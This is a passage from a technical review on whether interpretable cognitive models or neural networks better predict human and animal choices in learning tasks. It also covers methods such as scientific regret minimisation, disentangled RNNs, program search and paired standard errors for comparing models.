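- Q-learning
- Q-learning with perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome
- a generalised Q-learning model with 12 parameters, which keeps two values and two records of past choices for each button, all updated at different rates
- a logistic regression on the choices and rewards of the last 18 trials

Each model had one set of parameters per diagnostic group and predicted data from a participant it had not been fitted to. In every group, logistic regression had the best negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the four simpler models, and the LSTM had a better NLL than logistic regression.

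| Group | LSTM's advantage over logistic regression, NLL per trial | Share of runs that lasted one press |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.069 | 17% |
| Depression | 0.107 | 37% |
| Bipolar | 0.128 | 45% |

An advantage of 0.107 means the LSTM assigned about 11% higher probability, on average, to the choices people made. Dezfouli and colleagues chose the network's size and training time using the same participants they tested it on. This favours the network, but choosing these settings using the other two groups gave similar results.

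They then looked for the behaviour that explained the gap. Healthy and depressed participants were about 11 percentage points less likely to repeat a choice after a reward than after no reward. Standard Q-learning cannot produce this pattern, because a reward raises the value of the chosen option and no setting of α and β reverses the effect. The LSTM reproduced the pattern and also showed how people could leave a button after a reward and still favour the better one. The more rewards a button had already given, the less likely they were to leave it.

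The generalised model and the logistic regression could also reproduce switching after reward, so both would have passed if Dezfouli and colleagues had checked only that. The LSTM's lower NLL showed that both models were still missing something. Dezfouli and colleagues fed the trained models invented sequences of choices and rewards, had them make their own choices in the task, and found two more patterns. Healthy participants became slightly less likely to stay with a button the longer they had been pressing it. Bipolar participants, and to some extent depressed ones, tended to match the length of each run of presses to the one before, such as three left presses followed by three right ones. The simpler models could produce some single-press alternation, but not the longer matched runs. Even a generalised model with ten values per button and 140 parameters failed to produce them.

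The LSTM did not reveal these patterns on its own. The first set of invented sequences showed no matching of run lengths, and the researchers had to design another set after noticing this matching in the participants' data. They also accept that someone could write a Q-learning model that oscillates.

The LSTM had a clearly better NLL than the interpretable model, generalised Q-learning, but was hardly better at diagnosis. When Dezfouli and colleagues assigned each participant to the group whose model fitted them best, the LSTM was right for 52% of participants and generalised Q-learning for 50%.

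### Revising a theory against the network

A gap shows that a theory is incomplete, but not how to improve it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed a procedure for this:

1. Train a flexible network on a large dataset and fit the interpretable theory to the same data.
2. Find the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from the network's.
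3. Look for something these cases have in common and add it to the theory.
4. Refit the theory and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.
5. Test the additions in new experiments.

The second step is unusual because it compares the theory with the network's predictions. Researchers have long improved models by studying their largest errors, but they normally compare the model with the data. In a large dataset, the largest errors are often just noise. Suppose a person would choose A with probability 0.7 and the theory predicts 0.6. The theory is off by 0.1, but a single choice is recorded as 1 or 0, so it differs from the prediction by 0.4 or −0.6. A network that predicts 0.75 differs from the theory by 0.15, which has the right sign and roughly the right size.

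In general, let f be the true probability, g the theory's prediction, n the network's prediction, y the recorded choice and σ² the variance of the noise. On average,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

(n − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

In the example, σ² is 0.21 and the squared error that matters, (f − g)², is 0.01. Comparing the theory with the data therefore gives an average of 0.22, almost all of it noise, while comparing it with the network gives 0.0225. Agrawal and colleagues recommend using the network once its two extra terms add up to less than σ². Since f is unknown, they take the network starting to predict better than the theory as a practical sign that this condition is met.

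Their condition is not quite sufficient. A network that made exactly the same mistakes as the theory would meet it, but comparing the two would reveal nothing because they would never differ. The practical sign rules out this extreme case, but the comparison still can't reveal any mistakes the two models share.

Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The theory gave each type of character a value, added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and turned the totals into a probability with a softmax. It had 22 parameters and predicted 75.6% of decisions in dilemmas not used for fitting. A feedforward network with over 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%.

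The theory's largest disagreement with the data was a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. For the first dilemma, the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The 99.4% figure was therefore probably an error in the data, and changing the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

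The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In many of them, the car had to either hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. The theory's two penalties together outweighed the person's extra value, so it often predicted that people would spare the animal, but most spared the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of other circumstances, along with similar rules for age and other contrasts. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy was also 76.8%, and its AUC had risen from 0.814 to 0.830, just below the network's 0.833.

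A later addition made an exception for criminals, whom people did not favor over animals as they did other humans. In a new preregistered experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs.

The original gap was only 1.2 percentage points. Under the five-point tolerance used for Rashomon sets, the first theory and the network would have counted as tied, and a researcher who stopped there would have missed the exception for criminals. A small average gap can hide a large error in a few kinds of case. But closing the gap made the theory more complicated. By the fourth round it had separate terms for combinations of three conditions, such as when a car is heading for humans who are crossing illegally and can avoid them only by hitting animals.

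Agrawal and colleagues think it matters that people, rather than an algorithm, chose the new terms, because a network can pick up spurious features. Models trained on medical images, for example, learned to recognise the hospital. A researcher can leave such a feature out of the theory, but the theory may then never predict as well as the network.

### Ten million games of 4-in-a-row

The Moral Machine theory caught up in four rounds, but a theory of planning in a board game stayed well behind. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) used 10.9 million games of 4-in-a-row that people played against a computer on a mobile app. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

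The theory, which earlier studies had tested and refined, assumes that players look ahead. It scores a position by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then explores promising moves and the opponent's likely replies, and drops moves that look poor. To imitate human lapses, it adds random noise and sometimes ignores a pattern. The network was feedforward rather than recurrent and received only the current board. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 versions of increasing size, until increasing the size further helped little.

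On held-out games, the best network had an NLL of 1.87 and predicted 41.7% of moves, while the theory had an NLL of 2.17 and predicted 34.9%. Comparing the theory with the data gave little guidance, because most positions after the first few moves occurred only once. In 2.7 million positions the theory favoured a move other than the one the player made, and there was no way to tell whether the theory had failed or the player had slipped. Many of the theory's worst predictions were for moves that the network could not predict either, such as those that overlooked an immediate win.

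Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the theory's probabilities for the next move are from the network's. They inspected the top of the list by hand and made three revisions, each added to the one before:

- **Corner openings.** Players often start in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. A bonus for corner squares improved the NLL very slightly.
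- **Defence.** The theory often ignored an opponent who was about to win. It gave attacking moves such high scores that it dropped the defensive move before exploring it. An extra weight for immediate threats corrected this and brought the largest improvement.
- **Hopeless patterns.** Players sometimes seemed to build or block lines that had no room for a fourth piece. Adding such patterns brought no further improvement.

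Finding the fault in defence is a good argument for the method. The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the theory that each seemed reasonable alone, and Kuperwajs and colleagues think it would have been nearly impossible to find without the network. But the best revision lowered the NLL by only 0.03, about a tenth of the 0.30 gap. The network shows that much more of the players' behaviour is predictable, and nobody yet knows what most of that additional behaviour consists of.

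Kuperwajs and colleagues say that the method needs a lot of data and is less useful for simple tasks, where researchers can examine every kind of situation directly. Most reward-learning experiments have far less data than either of these studies.

### How far the network's standard reaches

Training a new network for every experiment takes a lot of resources, so some researchers use one network for many. The best known is Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters that its developers trained further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they used Centaur for scientific regret minimisation. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated an explanation of how people choose between products with several attributes, which the researchers turned into a formal model.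 They then revised the formal model using cases that Centaur predicted well but it did not, until it predicted choices as well as Centaur while remaining interpretable.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined how far such a standard can be trusted by training 14 smaller language models on the same data. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models they could compare most directly had NLLs between 0.509 and 0.537, and Centaur fell within the same range. When models of such different sizes score almost the same, they may be close to the noise ceiling. On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better. Those scores are weak evidence of where the ceiling is, because a better network would probably improve on them.

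Oh and Gobet conclude that these models can estimate the noise ceiling only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. Even for those experiments, they add, the limit may come from the training method rather than from human randomness. The last doubling of the data also still lowered the largest model's NLL slightly, by 0.008. A theory that matches such a network therefore matches a good estimate of what is predictable, but might still be improved.

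They also state that the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". This partly answers the complaint, which Ma and Peters discuss, that using a network to model the mind replaces one black box with another. In scientific regret minimisation, the network is only a measuring instrument, and the explanation has to come from the theory.

### When the network wins for uninteresting reasons

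A network can also predict better by learning things that don't belong in a theory of learning. Dezfouli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own LSTM. It may infer what kind of person a participant is from their first few choices and use this to predict the rest, which the participant's brain presumably doesn't do.

Such an advantage can be large. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time, the other half repeat it 60% of the time, and rewards affect no one. A model with one repetition rate for everyone does best with 75%, which gives an NLL of 0.562. A model that uses each person's own rate has an average NLL of 0.499. The difference of 0.063 is almost as large as the LSTM's advantage among healthy participants, although neither model learns from reward. Even the matching of run lengths could partly reflect stable habits, since someone who usually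 makes short runs will tend to follow one short run with another.

Defenders of the network reply that this has to be shown. If a habit explains the gap, adding the habit to the simple model should close it. Corner openings in 4-in-a-row are a clear test, because they are a habit with no strategic purpose and the network had learned them. Adding them to the theory made almost no difference. The network also had no information about who was playing, beyond what it could infer from the pieces on the board.

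Oh and Gobet tested a related suspicion, that networks like Centaur mostly continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. Across 27 experiments, they removed parts of a model's input and measured how much of its improvement over guessing remained. Without the task instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced the details of the stimuli and the feedback with vague placeholders, the models did worse than guessing. The models clearly use what participants saw, but some of the drop may come from unfamiliar text, because such placeholders did not appear in their training data. A model trained from the start on choice histories alone would better test how much those histories can predict.

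It remains unclear whether the LSTM of Dezfouli and colleagues predicts better than Q-learning because it recognises types of people. They added perseveration and longer records of past choices to Q-learning, and the LSTM still predicted better. But those records track how often a person pressed each button, not how often that person switches. A direct test would give the Q-learning model a running estimate of each participant's tendency to switch, based on their earlier trials. If that closed the gap, the LSTM's advantage would have come from recognising types of people, and it would not be evidence against Q-learning as an account of how rewards change choices.

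## The view that the choice can be avoided by constraining or searching for models

Both views above compare a researcher's small theory with a large network that nobody can read. Other researchers try to build a single model with the strengths of both. Some restrict a recurrent network until a person can follow what it does. Others have a computer search for an equation or a short program that predicts as well as a network, as NEAR did for labelled behaviour. If either approach works, researchers don't have to give up accuracy for readability. But the model that people read must also be the one whose accuracy was measured, and in several of these studies they are different models.

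### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues fitted gated recurrent units (GRUs) with as few as one to four units to the choices of individual animals in three tasks. In the reversal task, one of two options is rewarded more often, and the better option switches without warning. In the two-stage task, each of two actions usually leads to its own second-stage state but sometimes to the other action's, and the chance of a reward depends on the state reached. The third is a two-stage task in which the actions' usual destinations also swap from time to time.

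The networks were compared with more than 30 classical models from three families. Model-free learning, such as Q-learning, credits a reward to the action that came before it. Model-based learning assigns values to the second states and calculates each action's value from the states it usually leads to. Bayesian models track the probability that an option is currently the better one. Many of the classical models also included features such as forgetting or a tendency to repeat choices.

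Psychologists often compare such models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes models for each parameter in a way that Katahira considers unsuitable for networks. Ji-An and colleagues also rejected it, partly because it estimates only how well a model would predict new outcomes for inputs it has already seen. They instead used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out trials.

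The best-scoring model in every animal dataset was a network. A network with a given number of units also beat every classical model with the same number of dynamical variables.

| Task | Subjects | Trials per subject | Units in the best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 monkeys | about 7,750 | 2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | about 8,500 | 2 |
| Two-stage with swapping destinations | 17 mice | about 13,500 | 4 |
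| Reversal with three options | 1,010 people | 160 | 5–20 |
| Bandit with four options | 918 people | 150 | 5–20 |
| Two-stage with a choice at each stage | 1,961 people | 200 | 5–20 |

For the rats, the two-unit network was not significantly worse than the best network. Larger networks did no better on the animal data. The classical models did worse, though Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements over them as numerically modest.

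In simulations where a known Q-learning or Bayesian agent made the choices, the tiny networks predicted those choices about as well as the agent's own equations did. Their extra flexibility therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, when the simpler model was correct.

The one-unit networks for the animal data were modified GRUs with a separate set of weights for every combination of inputs. Each network's single changing quantity therefore had four update rules in the reversal task and eight in the two-stage tasks. By the published equations, that makes 36 or 72 recurrent weights and biases for one unit. An ordinary one-unit GRU predicted less well.

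### Reading a one-unit network

A one-unit network can be interpreted because its whole state amounts to a preference, the log-odds L of choosing A over B. L is zero when the animal is indifferent and positive when it prefers A. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L on each trial against L, with one curve for each kind of trial. The reversal task has four curves, one for each combination of choice (A or B) and outcome (reward or no reward).

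It helps to see first what Q-learning looks like on such a plot. Take the simplest version, in which the values of A and B are always equal and opposite. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a strongest possible preference of 3, the curves are:

after a reward for A: change in L = 0.3 · (3 − L)

after a reward for B: change in L = 0.3 · (−3 − L)

after no reward: change in L = −0.3 · L

An indifferent animal that receives a reward for A moves from L = 0 to L = 0.9, which raises its probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.71. If it had strongly preferred B, at L = −2, the same reward would have raised L by 1.5, because the reward would have been more surprising. At L = 3, the reward would leave L unchanged. Each curve is a straight line whose slope is minus the learning rate. It crosses zero where the preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

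A Bayesian model produces a different plot. If one option pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, a failure of A and a reward for B are equally good evidence that B is better, so their curves coincide. The preference never settles at indifference. The curves also bend, because an animal that is almost sure about B changes its mind very little after one surprising reward for A.

The network fitted to one monkey's choices looked more like Q-learning. Unrewarded trials moved its preference towards indifference, and surprising rewards caused large changes. But it differed from Q-learning in three ways:

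- **The curves were bent**, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. The effective rate at any point is the change in L divided by the distance to the value where L would settle. If the curve for a rewarded A gave a change of 0.9 at L = 0 but only 1.0 at L = −2, the effective rates would be 0.3 and 0.2.
- **The two curves for unrewarded trials separated** when the preference was strong. Ji-An and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the current preference.
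- **Repeated rewards led to a stronger preference for one option** than for the other.

None of their classical models had any of these features.

With two units, the plot becomes a field of arrows showing where the state moves next. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's behavior, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero, as it would in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose A is worth 0.8, B is worth 0.3, and the monkey keeps choosing A without a reward. In Q-learning, A's value eventually falls below 0.3 and the preference reverses, whereas under the drift rule A's value only approaches 0.3 and the monkey ends up indifferent.

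Ji-An and colleagues added the drift rule to a classical model, and the new model nearly matched the two-unit network. This is the strongest support for the third view in their study, because the new model is an ordinary set of learning equations. Their method resembles scientific regret minimisation, except that the researchers could see the missing rule in the network itself instead of having to infer it from a list of disagreements.

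The networks for the two-stage task also revealed that a reward following an unusual transition left the animals nearly indifferent, which no classical model had predicted. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly tended to perform better (correlation of 0.62).

### Borrowing data from other subjects

The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the classical models, and with less data they did worse. Most human experiments provide far fewer trials. Ji-An and colleagues therefore used a method called knowledge distillation, in which a large network trained on many subjects helps to train a small one for each subject:

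1. They trained a "teacher" network with 20 units on the choices of all subjects. It also received each subject's identity, so it could learn how individuals differ.
2. They ran the teacher through one subject's record and noted the probability it gave to each option on every trial.
3. They trained a tiny "student" network on the same record to reproduce those probabilities.
4. They scored the student on that subject's real choices, using trials kept out of the training.

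The third step needs less data because a good estimate of a probability is less noisy than a single choice. Scientific regret minimisation compares a theory with a network for the same reason. But the student will also copy the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher makes an unusual subject look too much like the others, the student will too.

In a test on one mouse, the student outperformed the best model-free model with only 350 trials. The same kind of network needed 3,000 trials when it learned from the mouse's choices alone. However, the teacher had also learned from 16 other mice, with an average of more than 13,000 trials each. The 350 trials are therefore the data needed from one more animal once a large dataset exists. The paper describes no similar pooling for the model-free model, which might also have improved with information from the other mice.

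### Why people are harder

Distillation made it possible to fit networks to individual people, but the best student networks had 5 to 20 units. Networks with two to four units still beat classical models with the same number of dynamical variables. Ji-An and colleagues think the networks needed more units to fit people because the human tasks were more complex and human thinking is richer.

The plotting method described above doesn't work for a twenty-unit network. For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues used a method they call dynamical regression. For each kind of trial, it approximates the change in each preference as a constant plus a weighted sum of the current preferences. The weights show, for instance, whether a strong preference for one option slows the growth of another.

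They applied the method only to networks whose units each stood for one option or one choice between two options. The networks they interpreted for human behavior therefore had three or four units, fewer than the best-scoring networks had. The method also fits straight lines, so it would miss bends like those in the one-unit network fitted to the monkey's behavior.

The smaller networks still showed that, in the task with three options, the outcome of a choice also changed people's preferences for the options they had not chosen. Adding this effect to a classical model improved its predictions. But no single network was both readable and among the best predictors on the human data, as one had been on the animal data.

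Other groups restrict different parts of the model. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* infers agents with only a few discrete memory states. The rule "leave an option after two losses in a row" needs four states, one for each combination of the current option and the number of recent losses (zero or one). Agents with few states reproduced the behaviour of rats and mice with high accuracy, and some were equivalent to known decision models. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* keeps the structure of a cognitive model and replaces only some of its equations with small networks.

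### A network that pays for what it remembers

A researcher who limits the number of units has to choose that number in advance. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) started with five dynamical variables and penalized the network for using them. Each variable has its own small network that updates it. Every variable, and every input to an update, must pass through a noisy channel before the rest of the network can use it.

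If the value entering a channel is z, the value that comes out is a random draw with mean m · z and standard deviation s. Training adjusts both m and s. The channel's cost on each trial measures how far this distribution is from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

cost = ½ · (m²z² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A channel with m = 0 and s = 1 costs nothing and transmits nothing, so it is closed. A channel with m = 1 and s = 0.1 transmits a value of z = 1 quite accurately and costs 2.3. Training minimises

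prediction error + price × total cost of all channels

With a penalty weight of 0.001, keeping that channel open adds 0.0023 per trial to the loss, so the channel is worth using only if it lowers the NLL by more than that. With a weight of 0.03, it must lower the NLL by about 0.07. NEAR also penalizes complexity, but it does so by counting the rules in a program, whereas this network's training penalizes the information passing through its channels. After training, a researcher can see from the open channels which variables matter and what each one depends on.

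Miller and colleagues first tried the method on 500,000 choices from a simulated Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 3, the settings used in the first worked example above. Three of the five variables closed. The other two closely followed the agent's values for the two options, and each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option. The method also recovered a very different learning rule, in which one variable tracks the average reward and helps update the other.

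They then fitted networks to 20 rats choosing between two options whose reward probabilities drifted. The strongest handcrafted model for these data has three parts: a fast tendency to seek rewards, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. Miller and colleagues compared normalised likelihoods on held-out sessions. With a penalty of 0.003, the disentangled network did about as well as the handcrafted model. With a penalty of 0.001, it did slightly better and nearly matched an LSTM, whose size and training time they had tuned on other rats.

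The study interprets three networks in detail, all fitted to one rat, with penalty weights of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003. They use one, two and three variables respectively. In the three-variable network, a very slow variable changes how the other two are updated, which does not happen in the handcrafted model. None of the three has a weight of 0.001, the setting at which the method matched the LSTM, so the study demonstrates readability and equal accuracy at different settings. The compromise between the two is small here because the handcrafted model was already close to the LSTM.

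Miller and colleagues regard the resulting models as hypotheses, because a simple model that predicts behaviour may still differ from what the brain does. They also expect the method to need large datasets.

### From a fitted network to an equation

Even a small network consists of weights, and a psychologist would usually prefer an equation. One way to get an equation is to record the network's state before and after each trial and look for a formula that reproduces the changes. For a network that has learned the value Q of the chosen option, a researcher might offer the candidate terms 1, Q, r, Q² and Q · r, where r is the reward. If the network had learned Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3, the result would be

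change in Q = 0.3 · r − 0.3 · Q

and the other three terms would get coefficients of zero. The method favours formulas with few terms, because a long enough list of terms could imitate almost any network.

Ji-An and colleagues arrived at the drift rule using symbolic regression, which also searches over the form of the equation. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* introduces SPICE, a framework that automatically derives equations from behaviour. SPICE fits recurrent networks to capture the hidden dynamics, then uses the fitted networks to find sparse equations.

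This approach can lose accuracy twice, first when the network is fitted to the behaviour and again when an equation replaces the network. In the second step, the equation is fitted to the network's output, which contains no behavioural noise, so Rudin's argument is no reason to expect a simple formula to be nearly as good. An equation that describes each one-step change well can also become inaccurate over 150 trials if small errors accumulate in its state. It therefore needs to be scored separately on real choices. Ji-An and colleagues did this by refitting the drift rule as a learning model and comparing it with the network.

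### Programs written by language models

Researchers can also skip the network and search for a program directly. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) does this with CogFunSearch, which, like AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to rewrite programs. These programs predict the next choice from past choices and rewards. The language model determines what each program stores and how it updates that information, so the search, unlike NEAR's, is not limited to a small set of building blocks. The programs beat the best handcrafted model for each of three species.

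Beating a handcrafted model is easier than matching a recurrent network. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the programs found by earlier searches with language models did not predict learning behaviour as well as networks do. Their newer system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve. It first searches only for the programs that predict best, then simplifies them. The researchers used half of the subjects in each dataset for the search and the other half to score the results.

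The table gives the advantage of the best-predicting programs in percentage points of normalised likelihood. The network is a GRU with up to 128 units.

| Dataset | Advantage over the handcrafted model | Advantage over the GRU |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.5 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two options | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Monkeys, three options | 0.5 | 1.0 |
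| Rats, two-stage task | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The programs and the GRUs differed by only 0.05 points on average, and Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the programs match the networks. But that average combines clearly worse scores for the programs on the human data with clearly better ones on the monkey data. The monkey result is weaker evidence for the programs because the GRU scored below even the handcrafted model there, probably because it had too little data. On the human data, where the GRU improved most on the handcrafted model, the programs did not achieve all of that improvement.

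The programs that predict best are also hard to read. One has 20 state variables, several of which do nearly the same thing. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, which depends on how many different operators and variables a program contains and how often they occur. By this measure, the programs were on average about 13 times as complex as the handcrafted models.

In the second stage, each program had to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the improvement over the handcrafted model. The programs in the 50% group were easy to understand and simpler than the handcrafted models, with 59% of their Halstead effort. Those in the 75% group took moderate effort to understand. Kasenberg and colleagues often could not fully understand those in the 90% group.

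These shares show roughly how much readability reduced predictive performance on the human data. The GRU was about 6.7 points better than the handcrafted model. A program that kept half of the 5.8-point improvement would be 2.9 points better than the handcrafted model and nearly 4 points worse than the GRU. At 90%, it would still be about 1.5 points worse than the GRU. Actual programs could score above their minimum, but the pattern is the same as with NEAR, where the longer program predicted better than the short, readable one.

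The simpler programs are still valuable, because nearly all of them predicted better than the handcrafted models and they suggested new ideas. In the human task, several programs appeared to update the value of the chosen option gradually. But when Kasenberg and colleagues removed parts of the code to see what mattered, they found that the latest reward could replace the old value. The values of the other options moved slowly towards the recent average reward.

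This account makes the surprising prediction that the latest reward encourages a person to repeat a choice, but earlier rewards encourage switching because they raise the values of the alternatives. The data showed this pattern, and the handcrafted model did not reproduce it. The check used the same dataset from which the programs were derived, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

### DisCo and the limits of a BIC comparison

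Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, introduced DisCo, a search that puts more weight on whether the programs make sense. One component rejects programs that use information a participant could not have had, and another removes redundant parameters. The first is needed because some programs, just before predicting a choice, increased the value of the option the participant actually chose. In one run without either component, the final program gave the participants' choices an average probability of more than 0.9, which suggests that the program was using the choices to predict themselves rather than that it was a good theory.

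Kwon and colleagues compared the programs with standard cognitive models by BIC:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the probability that the model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. They fitted each participant's parameters on the first half of the trials and calculated BIC on the second half. They started some searches from a standard model and others from a "null" model that contains no theory of the task.

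| Task | Standard model | DisCo, from the null model | DisCo, from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (two-stage task) | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning (three options) | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory (recognising words) | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The DisCo programs have lower scores in every row, but the reasons differ between tasks.

For planning, the improvement in prediction is real and fairly large. Another DisCo search, which started from a simpler model-free learner, averaged 221.2, and its best program has three parameters, the same number as the standard model. With equal penalties, a difference of 34 points means that the program gives each choice about 9% more probability. But Kwon and colleagues had simplified the standard model by removing the tendency to repeat choices and making both stages share one learning rate and one inverse temperature, so some of the gain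 might disappear against the full version. The program mainly adds forgetting, in which all values fade after each trial, and this is already a common extra in classical models.

**Learning.** The best program from the null model is ordinary Q-learning with one learning rate. The standard model has two, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for outcomes that are worse. If BIC counts the 45 trials in the second half, having one fewer parameter lowers BIC by ln(45) = 3.8 points, most of the 5.4-point difference. The rest comes from a better fit, but only by about 0.02 NLL per trial. This result supports a simpler model, but one that was already known.

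**Memory.** The standard model is signal detection theory, which has one parameter for how well a person tells old words from new ones and another for their general willingness to answer "old". Together, these set the probabilities of answering "old" to an old word and to a new word. The best program from the null model also has two parameters that set the same two probabilities. Apart from limits on the parameter values, the models can make the same predictions. The ten-point difference must therefore come from those limits or from the fitting procedure, and is not evidence about how memory works.

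The ranking on the memory task also depends on how the data are split. When Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored the models on all trials, the standard model had a BIC of 83.5 and the DisCo programs that started from it averaged 89.9. The best of these programs is signal detection theory with the response threshold confined to a narrow range. This restriction can help a model fitted to half the data predict the other half, but it cannot improve the model's fit to the data it was fitted on.

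A BIC comparison can show that a program predicts better than a particular standard model after a penalty for its parameters, but not that the program is as good as a network. Kwon and colleagues did not include a network, and adding one to the same table would not have helped. In the planning task, a two-unit GRU with 42 recurrent weights and biases would receive a penalty of 42 × ln(100), or 193 points. Random guessing scores only 277 there, so to score below DisCo's 221 the network would have to give the participants' choices an average probability of about 0.93. No model could predict such noisy behaviour that well, so BIC would favour the program however much better the network predicted. A fair comparison would use the NLL on held-out choices for both.

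## Whether a gap can be told from noise on a small dataset

Held-out negative log-likelihood (NLL) puts a network and a short program on the same scale, but the measured gap between them depends partly on chance. It is computed from a limited number of partly random choices made by a small sample of people. It would also change with a different split into training and test data, or with different random starting weights for the network. Trying several settings and reporting the best test score adds an error that always favors the model being tuned. A one-point gap therefore means little until we know how much gaps vary for these reasons.

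### The standard error of a paired gap

Suppose a network and a small model each predict about 70% of choices correctly, on separate test sets of 300 choices each. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that unlimited data would give. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, either way.

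Researchers can do much better by testing both models on the same choices, because the models tend to miss the same surprising ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each test item and working only with those differences. Miller writes about tests of language models, but the formula is general:

standard error of the gap = √(variance of the differences / n)

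For accuracy, the difference on each trial is 1 when only the network is right, −1 when only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. If only one model is right on 10% of trials and the gap is small, the variance is about 0.10 and the standard error is about √(0.10/n). The 95% confidence interval then has a half-width of 3.6 percentage points at 300 trials and 1.1 at 3,000.

With 300 trials, the comparison depends on about 30 choices that only one of the two models predicts correctly. If the network predicts 17 of them and the small model predicts the other 13, the network leads by 1.3 percentage points. Thirty fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

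For NLL, the difference on each trial is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the actual choice. If one model predicts 0.70 and the other 0.65 for the person from before, who picks A with probability 0.7 on every trial, the models have the same expected accuracy. The expected gap in NLL is 0.0056, with a half-width of 0.012 at 300 trials and 0.0037 at 3,000, so the larger test set would usually reveal the difference.

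### Trials from the same person

This formula assumes that the trials are independent, but trials from one person are not. If someone has a habit that only the network can represent, the network will do better on trial after trial from that person. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

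The simplest remedy is to calculate one gap per participant and divide the standard deviation of those gaps by the square root of the number of participants. When everyone contributes the same number of trials, the result nearly matches that of Miller's formula for grouped data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixed model that assumes the same correlation within every group. If the mixed model's standard error differs from Miller's, that assumption may be wrong.

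Suppose the true gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 20 participants, the standard error is 3/√20, or 0.67 points. The multiplier for a sample this small is 2.09 rather than 1.96, so the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is at least 1.4 points, however many trials each person completes. With few trials the interval is wider, because each person's gap is only roughly estimated. The table includes this trial noise, again assuming that one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of trials.

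| Participants | Trials each | Half-width if trials were independent | Half-width from participants' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The last two designs each have 12,000 trials, but the one with more people is much more informative about people in general.

Treating each trial as a data point is reasonable if the conclusion concerns only the subjects tested. Ji-An and colleagues had about 7,750 trials from each of two monkeys, enough to compare models of those two animals quite precisely. But the same data are very weak evidence about monkeys in general, because with only two subjects a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the mean.

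### What cross-validation adds

These calculations treat the trained models as fixed, whereas cross-validation trains a new one for each fold and uses every observation for both training and testing. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that the errors of different folds are therefore correlated, which makes the usual standard error too small. They propose a nested form of cross-validation that gave intervals of about the right width in many of their examples. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) proves that ordinary cross-validation can support valid intervals and tests in large samples. The proof requires a stable learning algorithm, roughly one whose predictions change little when one observation changes. A network trained on a few thousand choices may not meet this requirement.

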